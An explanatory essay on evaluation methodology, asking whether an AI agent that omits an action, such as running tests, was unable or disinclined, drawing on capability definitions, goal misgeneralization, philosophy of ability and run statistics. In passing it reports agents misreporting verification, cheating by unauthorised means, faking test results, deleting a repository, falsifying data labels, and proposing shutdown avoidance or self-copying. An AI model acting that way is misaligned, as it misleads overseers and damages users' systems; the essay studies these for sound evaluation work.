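# Instruction and fine-tuning as evidence that an AI agent could have acted

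## Unable or disinclined: the question and the argument

When an AI agent doesn't do something, evaluators often want to know whether it was unable or disinclined to do it. They commonly test this by telling the agent to do it, showing it examples, or training it a little further, and then checking whether it succeeds. If it does, they take the earlier inaction as a sign of what the agent prefers.

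A coding agent receives a bug report and access to a software project. It reads the code, edits two files and submits a patch, a set of changes for the maintainers to accept. One command would run the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should, but the agent never issues it. The evaluator then starts the same task afresh, adding only the line "Run the test suite before you finish" to the request. This time the agent runs the tests, reads the output and submits its patch. The evaluator concludes that the agent could have run the tests the first time and preferred not to.

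The example is only slightly simplified. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seldom wrote a test file while repairing software, but wrote one in nearly every task when the prompt asked for it. In the trials behind *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 ran a demonstration of its finished program every time and Google's Gemini Flash never did. That paper reports that weaker models do this less often, which hints that they lack the ability. GPT-5.2, however, solved almost as many problems as the best model in its comparison while writing hardly any tests, which suggests it was disinclined. Running a demonstration and writing a test file are different acts, so neither result settles how to explain the other. An evaluator who sees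 only the omission can't tell whether the agent was unable or disinclined.

### What an agent is, and how training shapes it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, they feed the network an enormous body of data, from which it acquires broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training. *Fine-tuning* means further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards. Developers may give the model worked examples to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or score its actions so that those that earn reward become more likely (reinforcement learning). Both methods change the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. An instruction in the prompt, the text that a model receives at the time of use,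 does not change the weights.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks of several steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. A language model becomes such an agent through the *harness*, a layer of ordinary software around it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness lets the model act through tools, observe the results and repeat the process until it reaches the goal. In the running example, the model writes the test command, and the harness executes it and adds the output to what the model reads next. "The agent did not run the tests" is therefore a statement about the model and harness together, since a harness that ends the session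 after a fixed number of steps can cause the omission by itself.

Reinforcement learning can leave habits that nobody chose. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, draws on a pool of 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments, each with its own data and tools. It rewards the agent only for passing one automatic check per task. Under such a scheme, a coding agent receives the same reward for a working patch whether or not it ran the tests. Training therefore strengthens the habit of testing only to the extent that testing produces more working patches, which may well be less than one would like. When Zhang and colleagues gave seven recent coding models tasks without any special reminder to check their work, the models ran a recognised check after only 6.2 to 13.6 per cent of the turns in which they edited a file, before editing again or stopping.

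### Capability, propensity, preference, elicitation

A *capability*, or ability, is what an agent would reliably succeed at if it tried, under stated conditions. The core of this definition comes from a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, summarised in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). It includes "reliably" because a single success may be luck. An agent may also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a child fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand how the question is worded. Cognitive scientists call the underlying capacity *competence* and its expression on a particular occasion *performance*.

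A *propensity* is how readily an agent does something it is able to do, in a given kind of situation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) uses the same contrast to sort earlier experiments on agents. It classifies one study of scheming, whose prompts strongly nudged the models, under capability. That seems right, because scheming after a strong nudge shows that a model can scheme but gives little evidence of how often it would.

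The two quantities also behave differently. More ability does not hurt, whereas an agent can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into a formula for the chance that a system with propensity θ succeeds at a task:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The limits l and u mark the range of propensity that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls outside that range, and A scales the peak to 1. As u goes to infinity, the formula becomes the standard one for ability, in which success only rises. The propensity to run tests fits the hill shape well enough. An agent that never tests will sometimes hand in broken patches, and one that tests compulsively wastes time. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins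 at Silent Forks* (2026) records a mild case of excess, in which an agent was instructed to run one test file once but ran it twice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing tests of propensity often fail to separate it from ability, because their situations also vary in difficulty.

The definition's clause about situations matters because a rate means little without the situation in which it was measured. According to *PropensityBench* (2025), models with a low propensity to use misaligned tools in standard tests (2.2 per cent for OpenAI's o3, for example) show a far higher one under pressure, up to 59.3 per cent.

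Saying that an agent has a *preference* is a stronger claim than saying it has a propensity. A preference is a stable ranking of outcomes or actions that explains an agent's choices across situations. Brown and Young (2026) show what evidence for one can look like in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering every pair from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. If an agent has a ranking, a single score for each object should be enough to predict its choices. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the rest, although nothing in training had required such consistency. That evidence rests on 276 pairings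 for each agent, whereas a skipped test suite is only one observation.

*Elicitation* is any method meant to make an agent show an ability it already has, whether by instructions, examples, tools or fine-tuning. The same methods can also teach new abilities, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent already had the one it shows. When an evaluator compares two trials, the *unprompted run* is the trial where the behaviour is possible but nothing in the prompt asks for it or points to it. The *instructed run* is the same trial with an explicit request for the behaviour.

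### Two ways to fail in a new environment

Developers train agents in many environments, hoping that what the agents learn will carry over to new ones, but it often carries over badly. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) attributes this to training within a narrow set of fixed environments, and notes that performance often collapses when the rules shift. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning in one of five environments at a time and tested it in all five. Training on a text simulation of household chores raised its success there from 13 to 92 per cent, but raised its average score in the other four by only five points. Training in a simple grid world cut its success at the household chores from 13 to 4.5 per cent. These are small models in simple worlds, and training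 on several environments together gave better overall results, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for a current frontier agent. Still, when an agent omits something in an unfamiliar setting, lost competence is a possible explanation.

The other explanation is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations. In one, the researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level full of obstacles and enemies. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. An agent that had lost its competence would have died or got stuck on the way.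 Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the agent be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they count the case as a failure of capability. One of their examples is an agent that keeps following a partner that leads it astray. Under their definition, we must first establish that an agent has the ability to carry out the intended goal before we can conclude that it has the wrong one. Instruction and fine-tuning can provide evidence of that ability.

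Each kind of failure needs its own remedy. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why, using an agent that plans with two learned components. One predicts where each action leads, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the scoring is wrong, they can do harm by helping the agent pursue the wrong goal.

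Suppose the coding agent skips the test suite because the new project uses an unfamiliar program for running tests. Documentation should help, and so should practice with more such programs. But if the agent skips the suite because training has left it aiming at patches that look finished, that practice won't help. It needs training in which some patches look finished but don't work. The coin experiment supports this. Its training levels already varied in layout, which did not prevent the failure, but placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of them helped a great deal.

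The risks differ as well. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent which capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. This somewhat understates the danger of accidents when agents have access to real systems. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test, lost a component that the deployment needed, and failed a task that it passed without the instruction. But an agent that causes an accident isn't trying to cause it, so it won't look for another way to do so if one is blocked.

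An evaluator who mistakes inability for disinclination will try to correct a goal that was fine, and one who mistakes disinclination for inability will make an agent more capable when it already uses its skill for the wrong thing.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the evaluator's reasoning about the test suite runs as follows.

1. The agent succeeds when instructed. This fails if the success is only apparent, as when an agent in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* announced that it had verified its changes with the test suite although the required check had not run.
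2. The ability shown is available in the unprompted situation. This fails if the instruction supplied part of the ability, for instance by naming a command that the agent would not have found by itself.
3. The agent registered that the act was open to it. This fails if running the suite never came up as an option, which is quite possible given that, as Ngo and colleagues note, language models do not reliably apply their knowledge in all contexts.
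4. Nothing else stopped it. This fails if a rule, a limit or a cost stood in the way, and testing does have a cost: the request for test files raised GPT-5.2's output by about a fifth in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

Conclusion: the agent preferred not to act.

The evaluator directly observes only the agent's success under instruction. The other premises concern the unprompted run, and a second run with a different prompt is at best indirect evidence about it. The argument also infers a preference by ruling out alternative explanations, so it is only as good as its list of alternatives. That list omits habit. Training may have left the coding agent with a routine of editing and then stopping, and such an agent could satisfy all four premises without preferring an untested patch to a tested one.

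## Stating which ability is claimed

When an evaluator says that the coding agent could have run the tests, "could" may mean several things, and an instructed run supports some of them much better than others. On the weakest reading, the model could have produced the test command and the harness would have accepted it. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) starts from a formal system with a similar notion, in which a group of agents can ensure an outcome if it has some joint action that brings the outcome about whatever everyone else does. Inability is the negation of this, so it differs from not acting, since a group may have such an action and not choose it. But the group need not know which action it is. A stranger can open a combination lock in this sense, because some sequence of digits would work. In the same sense, an agent that has never come across the project's test program can run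 the tests. Its failure to run them would not count as a preference, so the evaluator needs a more demanding notion of ability.

### Ability as what a little tuning brings out

One such notion comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex. It counts a model as capable of a task if the model has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent. Either of two conditions is sufficient. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task by prompting it, fine-tuning it on far less data than pre-training used, altering the network directly, or using another technique that draws on latent capabilities without adding new ones. The second is that the model can do another task that requires this one.

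Because these conditions are only sufficient, a failed attempt to bring out an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing. The first condition is also circular, because one must already know whether the capability was latent to know whether a technique qualifies. The limit on fine-tuning data helps to avoid this circularity, but only to the extent that one can measure how little training is little enough.

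The paper uses the definition to call a model misaligned with its user's intent if it produces B where the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of A and can distinguish situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. The last condition is a useful addition to the evaluator's argument, because an agent that can't tell when its user wants tests doesn't show reluctance by leaving them out.

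To apply this, the researchers took 158 small programming problems and wrote subtly buggy solutions for 30 of them. They then gave Codex each problem either alone or after three other solved problems, whose solutions were all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Good examples thus brought out an ability that the instruction mostly did not, so an agent that fails when instructed may still have the ability.

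The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned because the code it wrote after good examples showed that it was capable of better. They did not test the other required ability, detecting the instruction, but assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach it. They also considered the objection that buggy examples may be so unlike the training data that they impair the model's performance, in which case it is *not* capable of good code after such a prompt. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code contains plenty of poor work and they had chosen common mistakes, such as counting one step too far. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't test what the model can do after buggy examples. Given the objection, the claim that a model is "capable of writing correct code" is incomplete without "after a prompt of this kind".

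Shah and colleagues put the missing term into their definition. A model is capable of task X *in setting Y* if one can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, relative to learning X from scratch. Tuning may again mean a better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. They call the definition provisional, and they illustrate it with a toy case in which it is exact. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice by giving every available flight a score and taking the highest:

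score = θ₁ · cost + θ₂ · stops + θ₃ · night

Alice's own weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she likes cheap direct flights by day. From her past bookings the assistant learns the weights (1, −5, 2), which fit those bookings equally well but favour expensive flights at night. If quick tuning means resetting these three weights, the assistant is capable of booking as Alice wishes. It is also capable of always choosing the most expensive flight, with weights (1, 0, 0). It is not capable of choosing the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because that would need a feature it doesn't have. A wrong goal is easy to distinguish from a missing ability in this example, but in a network with billions of weights, nobody knows which changes to the weights should count as quick.

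Both definitions also count what a somewhat altered model does as an ability of the existing model. This is harmless for prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, but it is a real problem for fine-tuning, which changes them.

### Ability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, address the gap by first defining the model. They define a language model as only its core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for each possible next token. The architecture and the weights determine this function. They count everything else as *background conditions*: the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, hidden prompts, content filters, tools and the wording of the request. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so on their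 definition it produces a second model. The second model's success is evidence about the first only if the tuning took very little computation, and even then the evidence is indirect.

They admit that the boundary is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever every evaluation holds fixed may count as part of the model. They also suggest that elaborate scaffolding around a model may amount to a new model. A claim about the coding agent as it works in deployment is therefore about the model and its harness together. If an evaluator raises the step limit for the instructed run, she is no longer testing the same agent.

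Their definition then runs as follows. A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which this holds reliably: whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, the model succeeds at X. "Trying" is their shorthand for the part about explanation, and it doesn't imply that the model has a will. To check for it, they change the input and watch the output, which should

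- change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and
- stay the same when she changes something that doesn't.

Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers "57". If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question is will also be correct here, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change. Its correct answer is therefore a coincidence and isn't evidence that it can add.

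The same check works on the coding agent. Suppose it issues a command that looks like a failed attempt to run the test suite. If moving the tests to another folder changes the command to match the new location, and rewording the bug report doesn't change the command, the agent was trying to run the tests.

To measure an ability, Harding and Sharadin would put many such queries to the model under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs on which it wasn't trying, and look at the success rate among the rest. If that rate is high under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. In symbols, leaving lucky successes aside:

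P(success) = P(tries) · P(success | tries)

An ordinary test score reflects both a model's propensity to try the intended task and its ability, meaning its chance of success once it tries. On this view, putting a few solved examples in a prompt helps get the model to try the intended task rather than another, whereas asking it to write out its reasoning raises its chance of success once it tries. Training on human ratings mostly lowers the chance of trying. A model trained this way seldom tries to produce hate speech, but its ability to do so has hardly changed, since the right prompt or a little further fine-tuning brings the behaviour back.

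The method has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin state. Different processes may produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and then only examining the model's internals could distinguish them. For very specific tasks, every change to the input may be relevant. And if the model tries on only a handful of queries, its success rate is based on very few attempts. This last problem is worst in the cases evaluators most want to settle, because an agent that nearly always omits an action leaves almost no attempts to score.

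### An agent that cannot try

The idea that being able to do something means that one would succeed if one tried is much older than language models, and so is the main objection to it. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces the idea's history. In 1912, G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something, in the sense that matters for free will, if she would do it were she to choose to. His successors replaced "choose" with "try", partly because people do some things without first choosing to. Most of them used "trying" to mean the action itself, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, rather than a separate mental event that comes before the action.

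Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm raised the objection in the 1960s. In Lehrer's example, as Kittle retells it, somebody offers Larry a bowl of red sweets. Larry has a pathological aversion to them and cannot even try to take one. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so it may still be true that he would succeed if he tried. The conditional analysis then wrongly implies that Larry can take a sweet.

An instructed run has the same weakness. Suppose that nothing the coding agent reads in the unprompted session mentions the test suite, and that training has left it with a routine of editing and submitting. It would have succeeded if it had begun to type a test command, but nothing in that session could have got it to begin. Adding the line "Run the test suite before you finish" gets it to begin, and its success then confirms only the conditional that it would succeed if it tried. The instruction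 may have produced the attempt that the unprompted agent could not start. In one respect, it is harder to attribute a preference to the agent than to Larry, who at least has an aversion, because the agent may have nothing for or against tests.

Harding and Sharadin run into the same difficulty with an imagined case, in which training on human ratings works so well that no prompt whatever gets the model to try to produce hate speech. One would want to say that the training removed the ability, although the conditional may remain true. They point to a repair by the philosophers Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, whose account Kittle sets out:

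An agent S can do X if and only if S has a practically available action A such that S would do X if S tried to do A.

An action is typically *practically available* to someone who could reasonably conclude in favour of doing it, given the goal in question. If Larry is so phobic that we can't imagine him trying to take a sweet, the account correctly implies that taking one isn't practically available to him.

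Kittle replies that phobias needn't work like that. Larry may not know that he has one. He may think the matter over, conclude that he should take a red sweet, and still be unable to reach for it. The repaired account wrongly implies that he can take it. Kittle thinks this counterexample reflects a deeper circularity. If trying is simply acting, then asking whether Larry can try is the same as asking whether he can act, which was the original question. Either the extra condition is a poor account of being able to try, and cases like Larry's are still counterexamples, or it is a good one, and it explains the ability by itself, so the conditional adds nothing.

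This objection seems hard to answer as a point about the meaning of "can". An evaluator doesn't need a non-circular definition of "can", but the dispute does give her something else to check. Besides finding out whether the agent would succeed if it tried, she has to find out whether it could have started trying in the situation where it did nothing.

Whether an agent ever starts unasked in comparable sessions is a better sign that it can start by itself than how likely it is to do so. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 seldom wrote a test file without a request, but the few it did write show that it can start by itself, at least in tasks of that sort. An agent that never does so provides no such evidence. Harding and Sharadin use probability instead, and count an action as available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely, given the input, to produce text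 that carries it out. If an agent issues the test command in one unprompted session out of a thousand, running the tests is barely available to it by this measure, and the repaired account puts it close to unable. Every strong disinclination would then count as a near-inability, and an evaluator could no longer investigate which of the two explains an agent's failure to act.

### General and specific ability

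Larry's problem is internal, but often the problem lies in an agent's surroundings. Kittle discusses a case in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair beside a lake and watches a child drown. Ben has the *general ability* to swim, meaning that he can do that kind of thing, but he lacks the *specific ability* to do it in this situation, with the cues and means present. Nobody would therefore infer from his inaction that he preferred to let the child drown.

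Harding and Sharadin describe a parallel case for a language model, in which a content filter catches every harmful output before a user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the system of model and filter lacks the specific ability. Philosophers say that the filter *masks* the ability, much as thick bubble wrap round a vase masks one's ability to break it. Similarly, a harness that blocks the test program masks a coding agent's ability to run tests. If the instructed run takes place without the block, it demonstrates the general ability but does not explain the omission.

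An agent can have a specific ability without the matching general ability, although many philosophers follow J. L. Austin in treating a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity to use it. In another example from Harding and Sharadin, Kevin works for an auctioneer and has memorised every vase that comes through the door. He reliably picks out the forgeries there, though he has no general ability to detect forged vases. A language model that reproduces memorised answers is in the same position as long as it is asked nothing new. A coding agent might likewise run the tests of one popular library because its training data contained the exact command. Its success there would be little evidence that it could run the tests of an unfamiliar project.

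Adding "under normal conditions" also fails to specify a general ability. In Kittle's counterexample, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. There are no normal conditions for memorising cards, and what "Mary can do it" means depends on the circumstances the speaker has in mind. Similarly, a prompt that suits one language model may not suit another. Readers therefore learn little from "the agent can run test suites" unless the evaluator states the conditions she means. If she wants to infer a preference from a session in which the agent did not run the tests, the conditions have to be those of that session.

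### The agent that follows the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues describe an agent as following a misleading partner, and their example shows how easily one can demonstrate one ability and claim another. The agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which studies how an agent can pick up behaviour by watching others. It moves through a simulated landscape of obstacles and coloured spheres. It earns reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which is set at random at the start of each episode, and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. It also observes its past reward. During training, an expert bot was sometimes present, which visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and remember the order, although it earned no reward specifically for following.

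Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next and never vanishes. The agent still steered skilfully among the obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert, collecting penalties and doing far worse than random movement would have. They concluded that its capabilities had carried over but its goal had not. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a clear loss of competence.

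Their own definition requires the agent to have the capabilities *necessary for the intended goal* in the new setting, so skilful steering isn't enough. In the intended behaviour they describe, the agent follows the anti-expert at first, notices a penalty, and then explores to find the order for itself. This takes several abilities, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Ability | Evidence |
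|---|---|
| Moving among obstacles | The agent does this with the expert and the anti-expert |
| Copying another's route | The same |
| Remembering an order | *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports recall long after the expert has left |
| Noticing a penalty | The agent receives its past reward as an observation; Shah and colleagues report no test of whether it uses it |
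| Leaving a partner because of a penalty | No demonstration in Shah and colleagues |
| Finding the order alone | No demonstration in Shah and colleagues |

Shah and colleagues list only two capabilities for the agent, traversing the environment and imitating another agent. Their appendix describes pairings with an expert, an anti-expert and a randomly moving bot, none of which isolates the last three abilities in the table. They say it is "straightforward in principle" for the agent to realise its mistake given the penalty, but an agent can receive a signal without having learned what to do about it.

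The agent's training gives some reason to expect each answer. The expert was present only part of the time, so the agent must sometimes have faced the spheres without a guide and may well have learned to search. But the expert was always right when it was present, so a penalty then meant that the agent had strayed from the expert's route and should follow more closely. Nothing in such training would teach an agent to treat a penalty as evidence against its partner. The agent may have followed the anti-expert because it had acquired the goal of following, or because it had never learned to do anything else when a partner was in view.

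The case fits the looser definition by Langosco and colleagues, which requires only that an agent act towards some goal and earn little reward. It is unclear whether it fits the stricter one. It would help to leave the agent alone with the spheres and see whether it finds the order, and to train it briefly with misleading partners and measure how soon it stops following them. According to Shah and colleagues, the agent's developers proposed a wider range of partners in training, but to fix the behaviour rather than to test what the agent could already do.

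An evaluator must therefore demonstrate the specific ability that is in doubt. For the coding agent, that depends on why one doubts that it could have run the tests. Suppose the project uses an unfamiliar test program, and the doubt is whether the agent can operate it. Telling the agent to run the tests without naming the command addresses that doubt, because the agent still has to find the program and make it work. But if the doubt is whether the agent can recognise, unasked, that a patch needs testing, the same instruction tells it that testing is needed, so even a perfect run of the test suite doesn't reduce that doubt.

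## Comparing instructed and unprompted runs

Suppose the evaluator is unsure whether the coding agent can operate this project's test program. One unprompted run and one instructed run, as in the opening example, provide very little evidence, because a language model picks each token partly at random. The agent might have run the tests the second time even without the extra line. The evaluator needs many runs of each kind to compare their success rates.

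### Setting up the runs

She first decides what counts as running the tests. It might mean that the agent issues the test command, that the suite runs to the end, or that the agent also corrects its patch when a test fails. These definitions can give very different rates, and if she chooses after seeing the results, she may well choose the one that fits her suspicion. Suppose she counts the tests as run only if the suite finishes before the agent submits its patch.

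She also needs a rule for discarding runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break into a simulated company network, and an infrastructure fault cut one run short. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the model succeeded in all 11 completed runs. Leaving out the twelfth is fair because the model didn't cause the fault. But it would be unfair to leave out runs in which an agent reached its step limit, since it often reaches the limit because it is struggling.

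AISI's checklist, described in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, includes establishing a baseline, choosing a type of analysis and running a pilot study. For the coding agent, a dozen pilot runs of each kind would show whether the test program starts inside the harness. They would also give a rough idea of how rare the behaviour is, and therefore how many runs the evaluator needs.

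Everything except the request then stays the same: the model version, harness, tools, bug reports, sampling settings and budget. The budget can change the result. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve the simulated network, so a 40-hour limit would have turned more than half of its successes into failures. If the coding agent has 50 steps in the unprompted runs, it should also have 50 in the instructed runs, and 50 should be enough to fix the bug and run the tests. The evaluator should also alternate the two kinds of run, because a developer may change a hosted model from one week to the next.

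The request should have the same wording and the same place in the prompt in every instructed run. Even one added line may give the agent information as well as an instruction, because it also reveals that a test suite exists.

The number of runs needed depends on the rates being compared. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who made only 100 runs would have an 84 per cent chance of seeing no case. As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour never occurs in n runs, its true rate may still be as high as 3/n, so 200 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1.5 per cent. AISI has released a tool that continues an evaluation while uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise or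 stable enough. This is much better than stopping as soon as the two rates look different, because repeated checks will eventually turn up a difference by chance.

Finally, somebody has to read the transcripts, because an apparent success may be false. A coding agent could, for example, replace the test suite with a script that prints "all tests passed". AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating pursued its goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and that models did not reliably admit this when asked. The transcripts are also needed to tell a failed attempt from no attempt, since the two look the same in a success rate but point to opposite explanations.

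### Two agents with the same unprompted rate

Instructed runs can distinguish agents that have the same unprompted success rate. In an invented example, agents A and B each run the tests successfully in 8 of 200 unprompted runs. When asked to run the tests, A succeeds in 164 of 200 runs and B in 10 of 200. The ratio in the table is the unprompted rate divided by the instructed rate, and the brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

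| Agent | Unprompted | Instructed | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% (2.0 to 7.7) | 82% (76.1 to 86.7) | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.10) | 78 (71 to 83) |
| B | 4% (2.0 to 7.7) | 5% (2.7 to 9.0) | 0.80 (0.32 to 1.99) | 1 (−3 to 5) |

An evaluator with only the unprompted runs would treat the two agents alike. The instructed runs show that A can operate the test program, and that it does so unasked about a twentieth as often as when asked, or a tenth as often at the top of the interval. Inability to operate the program therefore can't explain most of A's omissions. The cause need not be a preference, since A may never have noticed the suite. Inability could explain B's omissions, because an agent that succeeds in only 5 per cent of runs when asked would seldom succeed unasked, however much it wanted to.

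B's ratio is much less certain than the figure of 0.8 suggests. If an agent succeeds x times in n unprompted runs and y times in m instructed runs, a standard approximation for the interval around the ratio r works on the natural logarithm:

log r ± 1.96 · √(1/x − 1/n + 1/y − 1/m)

For B, the root is √(1/8 − 1/200 + 1/10 − 1/200), or about 0.46. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.91, and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 2.5. The interval therefore runs from 0.8 divided by 2.5 to 0.8 multiplied by 2.5. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small numbers of successes (the terms 1/8 and 1/10), and the 200 runs behind them reduce it very little. By chance alone, B could easily have had 6 or 14 successes when instructed instead of 10, which would have made the ratio 1.33 or 0.57.

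A's ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.0, almost as much as B's. But every value in A's interval supports the same conclusion, whereas B's interval includes both succeeding only a third as often without the request and succeeding more often without it. To determine B's ratio to within a factor of 1.25, the evaluator would need about 3,300 runs of each kind. The difference between B's two success rates is more useful here. The request raised B's success rate by at most 5 points, so any reluctance it overcame was preventing few successes.

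We still can't tell whether B is able to run the tests, because it may not have tried when asked. If the transcripts show that B issued a test command in 190 of its 200 instructed runs, then it succeeded in about one attempt in 19, which is good evidence of inability. But if B issued a test command in only 12 of those runs, then it succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts and ignored the request in the other 188 runs. Harding and Sharadin distinguish between trying and succeeding once one tries, and that distinction can reverse the conclusion about B. However, 12 attempts is a small sample, and B may have tried only where the tests were easy to run.

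The intervals also assume that the 200 runs are independent, and they won't be if the evaluator used only a few bug reports. With 20 bug reports, 10 runs on each, and a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same report, the usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Her 200 runs then give about as much information as 36 independent runs, so all the intervals should be much wider. It is better to use many bug reports with a few runs on each, use the same reports for both kinds of run, and compare the rates report by report. The comparison would also show whether A's successes all come from projects with a familiar test program.

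### From Codex to current models

In an early comparison of this kind, the Codex experiment of 2021, researchers ran the buggy prompts with and without an instruction to write correct code. The instruction helped only a little, so by that measure Codex would resemble agent B, which does about as badly when asked as when not asked. But Codex wrote better code after correct examples, which showed that it had the ability.

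A ratio near 1 is therefore evidence of inability only if a request is a good way to get the agent to try. Codex had learned to continue code and had no special training in following instructions, so a request was a poor way to get it to try. This problem is smaller with current agents, but it remains.

The gap between code written after good and after buggy examples grew with model size, which shows that the buggy prompts left more ability unused in larger models. This is worrying because a user who relies on a more capable model can lose more by giving it a bad prompt. But the widening gap doesn't establish that larger models were more inclined to imitate bugs, since a gap in percentage points has more room to grow when a model is more able. Suppose a small model solves 4 per cent of problems after good examples and 3 per cent after buggy ones, while a large model solves 40 and 30 per cent.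 The gap is ten times as wide for the large model, yet both models lose a quarter of their successes.

A recent comparison by Chen and colleagues is close to the design described here. GPT-5.2, which wrote test files mostly on request, resembles agent A.

Other studies vary the request without including an unprompted run. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used 76 written scenarios that give a model the chance to propose actions such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Each prompt ended with one of two short texts. One encouraged the model to keep control of what it needed to finish its task, and the other forbade behaviour such as deception and resistance to shutdown. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the responses. One version of Qwen3, an open model, proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.69 per cent of responses with the encouragement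 and 2.82 per cent with the prohibition.

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, and it shows that the model can both produce such responses and refrain from them. It doesn't show how often the model produces them when the prompt gives no instruction either way. An evaluator needs that rate to explain inaction, and it could fall between the two figures or outside them. The scoring also concerns only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the model could carry out what it proposed.

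Small differences in the same data mean very little. Under the prohibition, the rate was 2.82 per cent for a larger version of the model and 4.23 per cent for a smaller one. These percentages correspond to 2 and 3 responses out of 71, which is odd because the set has 76 scenarios. Whichever total is right, the difference is a single response. Hoscilowicz himself warns against reading anything into a few percentage points.

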